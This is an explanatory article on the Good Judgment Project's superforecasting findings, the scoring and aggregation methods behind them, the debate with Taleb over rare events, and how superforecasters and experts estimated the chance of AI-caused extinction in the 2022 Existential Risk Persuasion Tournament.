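# Barbara Mellers' superforecasting research and the debate over forecasting AI risk

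## What the Good Judgment Project found about accurate forecasting, 2011 to 2015

People who debate when advanced AI will arrive, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, rely on judgement because counting past cases can't answer either question. Many of them cite the Good Judgment Project (GJP), the research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Some use its findings to defend the low estimates of AI risk that forecasters with good records tend to give. Others doubt that people with good records on the kind of question GJP studied will forecast AI accurately.

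Barbara Mellers, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the project with her colleague Philip Tetlock. Her curriculum vitae, *Vita* (Mellers, 2026), lists the government grant that funded it, which she held with Tetlock and D. Moore. She is the first author of the main papers on what made the forecasts accurate. She was chief science officer of Good Judgment Inc. in 2015 and 2016. Since 2023 she has been on the advisory board of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity.

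Earlier research gave little reason to expect success. In 1988, Tetlock had asked professionals for the probabilities of political events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, recounts that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

### The tournament and its questions

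The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sponsored a competition in which five university-based groups collected probability forecasts from large numbers of people and tried to combine them into the most accurate predictions. IARPA wrote the questions, so no team could pick subjects that suited its methods. Over four years, the Good Judgment Project gathered more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on over 500 questions.

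Forecasters typically answered questions with a precise criterion and a deadline, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012 or whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011. The 199 questions of the first two years stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a review for the research group AI Impacts, the organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. That range excludes the very small probabilities common in arguments about extinction.

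The GJP recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They took about two hours of psychological and political tests. The GJP paid each volunteer $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

The GJP won easily. According to Tetlock's figures, quoted by Kokotajlo, the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and the rival universities by 30% to 70%. IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, according to Luckbox magazine's *The Superforecasters*.

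### How the Brier score works

All these percentages refer to the Brier score. For each possible answer, the score squares the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if that answer came true and 0 if it did not, and then adds up the squares. If a forecaster gives "yes" 75% and "no" 25%, and the answer is yes, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If the answer is no, the same forecast scores 1.125. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The rule is "strictly proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

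Even odds on a two-answer question always score 0.5. Some of the tournament's questions had three to five answers, and spreading the odds evenly across those scores worse, so random guessing averaged about 0.53 over the whole set. The 743 regular participants whom Mellers and colleagues analysed averaged 0.30.

The score rewards both calibration and knowledge of which way each question will go. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. On two-answer questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.32, and one who can say 93% will average about 0.13. The second has the lower, better score because she knows more about the outcomes.

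### Selecting talent

Mellers and colleagues tested whether accuracy in forecasting world politics was mostly luck, in which case early scores would be poor predictors of later ones. They took the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed and followed both groups through the remaining questions. The gap between the groups persisted throughout, averaging 0.54 standard deviations over two years.

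Test results only weakly predicted who would forecast well. Intelligence and political knowledge each correlated with error at −0.22 (a negative figure means that higher scores went with greater accuracy), and a measure of open-minded thinking correlated at only −0.10. Behaviour during the tournament predicted accuracy much better. The strongest single predictor was how often people updated their forecasts, which correlated with error at −0.49. Part of that correlation is almost automatic, since someone who returns to a question in its last week has newer information. When the researchers scored first forecasts alone, the effect of updating disappeared, but the links with knowledge, intelligence, training and teamwork remained.

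At the end of each year, the GJP named the top 2% of its participants superforecasters. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of them kept that status the next year, and that the correlation between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters was 0.65. If only luck had mattered, about 2% of superforecasters would have kept their status, so the result is strong evidence of a lasting skill at this kind of question.

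### Training and teams

The researchers tested training and teamwork experimentally. In the first year they randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, which combined three kinds of instruction (probability training, scenario training or none) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team of about 15). Probability training and teams produced the most accurate forecasts, and in the second year the researchers kept only those two methods and their controls.

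The training took about an hour to read. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how it taught forecasters to correct biases, use reference classes, and follow simple rules such as averaging several estimates when they are available. Trained forecasters did better in all four years, and the effect was still measurable months after the training. The effect was modest. Training correlated with error at −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people.

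The reference-class advice is also called the outside view. Before reading the news about Assad, the forecaster asks how often rulers facing a revolt have lost power within a few months, then adjusts for the particulars of Syria. In later years the GJP asked trained forecasters to tag their written explanations with the principles they had used, and they tagged 69% of the explanations. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. This finding is weaker than the training result because the GJP didn't assign the principles at random. Forecasters may have used comparison classes on questions where a good class was easy to find, and those questions may have been easier to forecast by any method.

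Teams had a larger effect than training. Their members shared articles, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's reasoning, after being taught how to do so without sliding into conformity. Team membership correlated with error at −0.30, and Kokotajlo quotes a figure of 23% greater accuracy for teams than for individuals. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, 2018) analysed the text of team discussions and found that more cooperative teams and teams that reasoned explicitly about probabilities did better. That part of the study is correlational, and a team that is already doing well may find it easier to cooperate.

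The GJP also put its superforecasters into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that as a group they held their accuracy for two years running, although statisticians would normally expect top scorers to slip back towards the average in their second year, since some of them were lucky in the first. The paper attributes this to superforecasters being "partly discovered and partly created". Its design cannot separate selection from the effects of special treatment, because people earned their places, so there was no random control group, and the selected forecasters received able colleagues and a new title at the same time.

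### Combining the forecasts

The official predictions came from aggregation, the combining of many people's forecasts into one. The GJP's most successful method began with an average but did not stop there. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records or greater effort, and then pushed the result away from 50%. This last step is called extremizing. In its simplest form, with n forecasters giving probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the combined probability P satisfies

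log(P / (1 − P)) = a × (1/n) × Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here log(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds, and a is a number estimated from data. Suppose the forecasters' average log-odds correspond to a probability of 70%. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.85. Multiplying by a = 2 gives 1.69, which corresponds to odds of 5.44 and a probability of about 84%. If a is 1, the average is unchanged, and if a is below 1, the forecast moves towards 50%.

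A crowd's forecast should be more confident than its average member's when the members have different evidence. If several people have each seen a different piece of evidence for the same outcome, and each says 70%, somebody who had seen all the evidence would give a higher probability. But if they had all read the same article, their agreement would add nothing and extremizing would make the forecast worse. The right value of a therefore depends on how much information the crowd shares, and it has to be estimated from past questions. The value matters far more near 0% and 100%. For example, a = 2 turns 1% into about 0.01%.

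According to the 2019 chapter, 86% of almost a million of these combined forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the algorithm beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%. That comparison does not measure the effect of the algorithm alone, because it could also use forecasts from trained people, teams and superforecasters.

### Bias, information and noise

The GJP's founders designed its training to remove biases and its elite teams to bring together people who spotted subtle clues. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), which Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote, reanalyzed the project's data and found that these methods had worked mostly for other reasons.

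Their model splits forecasting error into three parts: information, noise and bias. Suppose a forecaster must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. If she knows neither result, she should say 25%. If she learns the first result, she will say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, and this variation is information because it follows the outcome. If she instead sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, her forecasts will vary just as much, but the variation is noise because it has no connection to the outcome. If she wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, her forecasts will be too high on average, which is bias.

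In the model, each real event has a hidden quantity, Z*, that sums up everything relevant to the outcome, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of Z*, called Z. Bias is the difference between the average of Z and the average of Z*, information is the covariance of the two, and noise is the remaining variance in Z. The researchers fitted the model to questions that had two possible answers and were open for at most 180 days, recoding each so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They then calculated how much of each improvement in the Brier score came from changes in bias, information and noise. Because these three interact, the researchers averaged the results over all six possible orders of changing them.

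The table gives their results for forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved. Their Brier scale runs from 0 to 1, so the scores are half what they would be on the two-answer scale above. The last three columns show the model's estimate of the improvement from each part, as a percentage of the first group's score.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
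| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained: individuals and teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals and teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently, for example by showing them that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Teamwork reduced both noise and bias and increased information, which makes sense if team members correct one another's mistakes and share news. Superforecasters had the least noise of any group, and Satopää and colleagues conclude that their accuracy comes more from discipline than from unusually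 sharp readings of events. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging a crowd's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

This model counts overconfidence as "noise" because random error in people's readings makes their forecasts too extreme, though most psychologists would call it a bias. So the finding shows that the anti-bias training did little to correct the general tendency to overestimate or underestimate change, but the training may still have reduced overconfidence.

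Only about 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups expected change too often. Someone who had given every question a 19% chance of change would have scored about 0.15 on the scale in the table, better than individuals with or without training and slightly worse than trained teams. No forecaster could have known the exact figure beforehand, but the comparison helps explain why the outside view was such good advice in this tournament. It also suggests that part of the forecasters' skill was the patience to assume that most things would stay as they were.

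Superforecasters sometimes took this too far. In the last ten days or so before a question closed, they became more biased than regular teams and underestimated the chance of change. The researchers guess that the competition tempted them to round small probabilities down to zero, which improves scores slightly on most questions but occasionally hurts them badly.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

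The best-known claim about the project is that superforecasters outperformed professional analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. The claim originated in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who reported the figure without publishing any data. People now cite numbers from a later study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, and colleagues. They compared GJP forecasts with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market in which analysts traded on the outcomes of events and the price served as the forecast. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

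Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined what this result could support in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a March 2022 review for the consultancy Arb. The result compared a weighted and extremized pool of the GJP's survey forecasts with the analysts' market price, and markets with few active traders tend to be less accurate than well-designed pools. GJP volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they traded in their own prediction market, but the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% may therefore come from how the forecasts were aggregated, and nobody has published a test of the same algorithm on the analysts' forecasts.

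The winning pool contained thousands of regular participants and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin got this wrong in the first version of their review, as had a 2017 paper with Mellers as first author, and they corrected their text after a reader objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment Inc., confirmed in a reply that no direct comparison of superforecasters with the analysts' market exists. They offer an indirect one: a year later, a market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the pooling method that had beaten the analysts. This is suggestive, but it combines results from different years and different sets of questions.

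It is also unclear how much expertise the market captured. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting for policymakers, pointed out in the discussion of the review that analysts specialise, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. The market was also not the intelligence community's normal product. One study claimed that it was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, but the reports contained few numbers, so five outside analysts had to read them and guess the probabilities the writers had in mind. Mandel (2019) disputed the study's conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is…*, a commentary on it. The readers' scores for the reports correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the scores for their own forecasts, so the exercise may have measured the readers' accuracy rather than that of the reports.

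It is still impressive that volunteers without secret information, when their forecasts were combined well, beat a market of professionals who had it, but this does not establish that good generalists beat experts. Leech and Yagudin found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on equal terms, and the forecasters were ahead by about 3%. In the study they considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but left open whether they beat experts. They were 40% confident that expertise might bring significant gains in technical fields such as machine learning.

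## Whether the findings extend to rare and distant events, 2017 to 2024

The Good Judgment Project's questions closed within months, but people who worry about AI want to know about events that may be decades away and may never happen. Kokotajlo faced this problem in 2019, when he reviewed the project for AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive. He mainly advised using the outside view far more than people naturally do. He based this partly on the project's finding about comparison classes and partly on the experts' weak results in Tetlock's earlier study.

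He also pointed out that people who did well on one kind of question in the tournament tended to do well on others, regardless of region, format or how long the question stayed open. He thought this suggested general skills for finding the truth rather than tricks that work only in geopolitics. Over the four years, superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an outcome than regular forecasters were 100 days before it.

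But 300 days is still short. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the research offered no direct evidence about the events AI Impacts cared about, or about whether reference classes would help to forecast them. He quoted Tetlock's view that nobody had shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

Choosing a reference class is also harder for advanced AI than for a ruler facing a revolt. One person might compare AI with earlier technologies, which never came close to wiping out humanity, and another with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for other species. Kokotajlo cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who calls this argument "reference class tennis" because each side insists that its own comparison is right. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that it was fairly easy to predict the falling price of computer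 hardware but very difficult to predict the appearance of new technologies.

### Do the skills transfer to other tasks?

Mellers studied whether people who forecast politics well also reason well in general. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports two online surveys of superforecasters, regular forecasters from the tournament and undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 students, and the second had 67, 90 and 186.

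In one problem, participants estimated how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive in a screening at age 40. Of the women screened, 1% have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it test positive, so the answer is 80 out of 1,030, or about 7.8%. Among superforecasters, 40% came within a percentage point of this, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of students. Superforecasters also did best on the other four problems of this type. When Mellers and colleagues combined each person's results into one score per survey, the score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second.

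This is relevant to rare events because people often misjudge them by neglecting base rates. However, the regular forecasters had received no probability training and had worked alone, so part of the gap may come from training and practice. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually as far off as everyone else who got it wrong. The problems also supplied every number needed for the answer, so the surveys didn't test whether forecasters could find the base rate and judge the strength of the evidence, as someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to do.

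### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Luke Muehlhauser, working on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence of long-range skill in old forecasts whose deadlines had passed. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, he wrote that it was difficult to learn much from them because they were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

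On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The specialists also beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Errors grew with forecast length about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

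Some forecasting skill can last for 25 years, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries that became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage in spotting real changes rests on three cases. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. None of the specialists or generalists they compared had qualified as superforecasters, so the results can't show whether superforecasters would keep their advantage over 25 years.

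The study also can't show whether anyone is good at estimating small probabilities. Participants had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 0.4% and someone who thought it was 3% would both have answered zero. Participants gave that answer 65% of the time.

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within the next 25 years. The specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, and the specialists scored worse. People who give a disaster a low probability get better scores for as long as it doesn't happen, even if their estimates were too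 low.

### The exchange with Nassim Taleb

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has argued that tournaments are the wrong tool for extreme risks. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called superforecasting a "masquerade". Their subject was COVID-19, and their argument is about fat-tailed quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few enormous events can outweigh all the others put together. For large values of K, the chance that such a quantity X exceeds K is roughly

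P(X > K) = (L / K)^α

Here L sets the scale and α measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average, so the average of past cases does not settle on a fixed value as more are added. Taleb and his co-authors put α for pandemic deaths below 1. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but past cases still give a poor estimate of it.

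Tournaments usually ask for the chance of passing a threshold, such as a million deaths. A government preparing for a pandemic also needs to know how far past the threshold the deaths could go. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the part of the expected loss that comes from events above K as

G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

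The first term is the threshold loss multiplied by its probability, and the integral adds the losses beyond the threshold. If α is above 1, the integral equals the first term divided by α − 1. Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, so the first term is 10,000 deaths for both. With α = 3 the integral adds 5,000 deaths, and with α = 1.1 it adds 100,000. A forecaster who gets the 1% exactly right therefore can't tell the government, from that probability alone, which disease is more dangerous.

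The mathematics is right, but it matters less for extinction than for pandemics. A question about extinction already specifies how bad the outcome is, so forecasters mainly have to estimate its probability. Nobody has shown that tournaments improve estimates of very small probabilities, and that objection does apply to extinction.

Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Mellers replied to Taleb in 2022 in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They said that their program had never aimed to assess extreme risks. IARPA had wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the three thought such answers were useful in themselves. They also argued that Taleb and his co-authors could not do without probabilities. Taleb's group accepted that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous. To separate these from the serious ones, somebody has to judge how likely each catastrophe is, even without writing down a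 number. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

They used signal detection theory to show how better forecasting and greater caution are compatible. In this theory, a forecaster sees evidence of varying strength about each possible threat. The evidence is stronger on average for real threats than for false ones, but the two ranges overlap. The forecaster's skill, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The forecaster raises the alarm whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

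If the cutoff is at the average for real threats, the forecaster catches half of them. The share of harmless cases that also set off the alarm is 1 − Φ(d′), the share of a normal distribution more than d′ standard deviations above its mean. Tetlock and colleagues assumed a d′ of 1 for superforecasters and 0.5 for regular forecasters, which gives false alarm rates of 16% and 31%. The curves are hypothetical and loosely based on GJP results for questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

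The superforecasters' advantage is much smaller when nearly every real threat must be caught. To catch 99% of real threats, they would have to accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases, compared with 96% for regular forecasters. False alarms also far outnumber correct ones when real threats are rare. If one possible threat in a thousand is real, a superforecaster who catches half of the real ones will raise about 320 false alarms for each one caught, and a regular forecaster about 620.

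Tetlock and colleagues conceded that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. They wrote that nobody had tested how well superforecasters handle extreme risks, so neither side knew how rare events had to be before the benefit disappeared. In their 2023 rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues rejected the idea that the two approaches were complementary and asked whether changing the estimated probability of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. It might not, but Tetlock and colleagues had given a more persuasive example, in which a US president raises his estimate of the probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019 and so has good reason to prepare. The president would still need a reason to trust the forecasters who gave the 10% estimate.

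### Why track records cannot settle small probabilities

In a footnote, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers said it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about extreme events. To see why, suppose Alice gives each of a series of independent events a 0.4% chance of happening, and Ben gives each a 3% chance. Superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament differed by about this much on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Suppose also that an observer trusts Alice and Ben equally at first and wants to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one of them.

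Each time an event happens, the odds move towards Ben by a factor of 0.03 / 0.004 = 7.5. Each time one fails to happen, they move towards Alice by a factor of only 0.996 / 0.97 = 1.027. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the target becomes ln 20, or about 2.996. If Ben is right, the average evidence in his favour from each question is

0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.004) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.996) = 0.06045 − 0.02566 = 0.03479

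Dividing 2.996 by 0.03479 gives about 86 questions. If Alice is right, the average evidence in her favour is

0.996 × ln(0.996 / 0.97) + 0.004 × ln(0.004 / 0.03) = 0.02635 − 0.00806 = 0.01829

This time it would take about 164 questions to tell Alice and Ben apart. These figures are averages, and luck matters a great deal, since a single event would cancel the evidence from about 76 questions on which nothing happened. If Alice and Ben had instead said 30% and 70%, about nine questions would have been enough. The GJP asked far more than nine, mostly in the range where forecasters are easy to tell apart.

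Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is a single question, and if it does, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. If it does not, the odds in favour of Alice's forecast will rise by a factor of 1.027. Researchers could ask about smaller disasters instead, but the answers to a hundred questions about AI in the same decade would not be independent, because many would depend on how quickly AI improved.

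The Brier score also gives forecasters little incentive to care about the difference. If the true chance is 3%, someone who says 0.4% scores on average only 0.00135 points per question worse than someone who says 3%, on the scale where regular GJP participants averaged 0.30. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggested logarithmic scoring for extreme risks, because it heavily penalises people who give a tiny probability to something that then happens. Logarithmic scoring would improve the incentive, but it would not reduce the number of questions needed, because the calculation above already uses logarithms.

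### Reciprocal scoring

Mellers and Tetlock helped to develop reciprocal scoring, a method for rewarding careful forecasts when nobody can check the answer in time. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting forecasters with good records into separate groups. Each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

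Forecasters could also match one another's answers without doing any work. In the paper's example, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Each answer is an equilibrium, because if all three give it, nobody can gain by switching alone.

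Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that one of the three does. Suppose also that everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same answer, and that the prize is worth the effort. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left. Expecting careful researchers to agree is a strong assumption for AI risk, where people who have studied the subject for years give very different estimates.

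Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to groups that could win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, covering each person's whole range of estimates, rewarding accuracy directly worked slightly better than reciprocal scoring. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but only on questions less than a month ahead, about subjects with plenty of data.

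The other study applied the method to a real policy problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number. The teams could not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

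The agreement between the teams therefore did not guarantee accuracy. They had read many of the same models and news stories, and other projections for 2020 were similar to theirs. Reciprocal scoring cannot detect a mistake that both groups make, and it rewards people for making the mistake if they expect the others to make it. It can also penalise a forecaster who knows something important that the other group has missed. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams so that somebody in each group is likely to find any useful information, but this would not help if both groups found the information and wrongly dismissed it. In a survey after the study, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the differences were usually small.

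In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged that ordinary forecasting tournaments were badly suited to existential risk and proposed reciprocal scoring as part of the solution. They thought the work would be worth doing even if it only improved forecasts one to five years ahead, because better preparation could save so many lives.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

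In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike. Narayanan and Kapoor say extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past cases and no reliable theory from which to calculate the risk. That leaves personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement. They add that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that someone is good at estimating tiny risks, which agrees with the calculation above.

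The best reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A government that lets companies build more powerful AI without restrictions is acting as if the danger is small enough to accept. Estimates too unreliable to justify restrictions can't show that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is high or low. This works well for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. But it doesn't help a government decide whether to halt development of more powerful AI, which would be very costly and might be justified only if the risk were high.

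Writing down probabilities can also expose bad reasoning. Kokotajlo once answered a series of online questions about the chance of extinction from different causes and realised partway through that his answers would add up to more than 100%. He thought he would have missed the mistake without numbers. But estimates can be consistent with each other and still be far too high or too low.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the events are rare or distant, partly because they let people see who has been consistently right about AI progress. This is a good reason to ask for forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next few years, because those can be scored in time to use the results.

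## Superforecasters and experts on the chance of AI extinction, 2022 to 2024

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats would kill much or all of humanity. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although one FRI post reverses these numbers. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

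Tetlock co-wrote the tournament's report. Mellers was not a co-author, but she is thanked in it for her comments. Her list of publications, which runs to March 2026, includes no title that suggests she has published her own estimate of AI risk.

### How the tournament worked

Matt Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes the four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. People typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

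FRI promised prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2024 or 2030. For questions with later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the forecasts of both superforecasters and experts. It also paid for written explanations that helped other people forecast better. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

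The table shows the median estimates for 2100. The totals for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and the AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later report from the institute by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The expert figures in the first two rows are from AI experts only.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
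|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters rated AI as a likelier cause of extinction than anything else FRI asked about, though people often cite their 0.38% estimate as a reason not to worry about it. They put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%. When FRI asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce these risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

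The superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war. The experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' estimate, compared with eight times for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for the other threats. Knowledge of AI therefore cannot fully explain the groups' disagreement.

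Many of the arguments for low estimates had little to do with AI. Several teams pointed out how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. They noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and argued that an AI that had defeated the major powers would gain little by hunting down isolated tribes. Others doubted that existing methods would lead to human-level AI, or noted that earlier predictions of it had failed. Forecasters with higher estimates pointed to rapid recent progress and to ways an AI might kill at scale, such as designing a pathogen.

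After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough, because the new question did not require AI to be the cause and only about 20 AI experts answered it. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

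### Why debate changed few minds

FRI paid people to persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suggest that when people won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong answer, they look for evidence that supports what they already think. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

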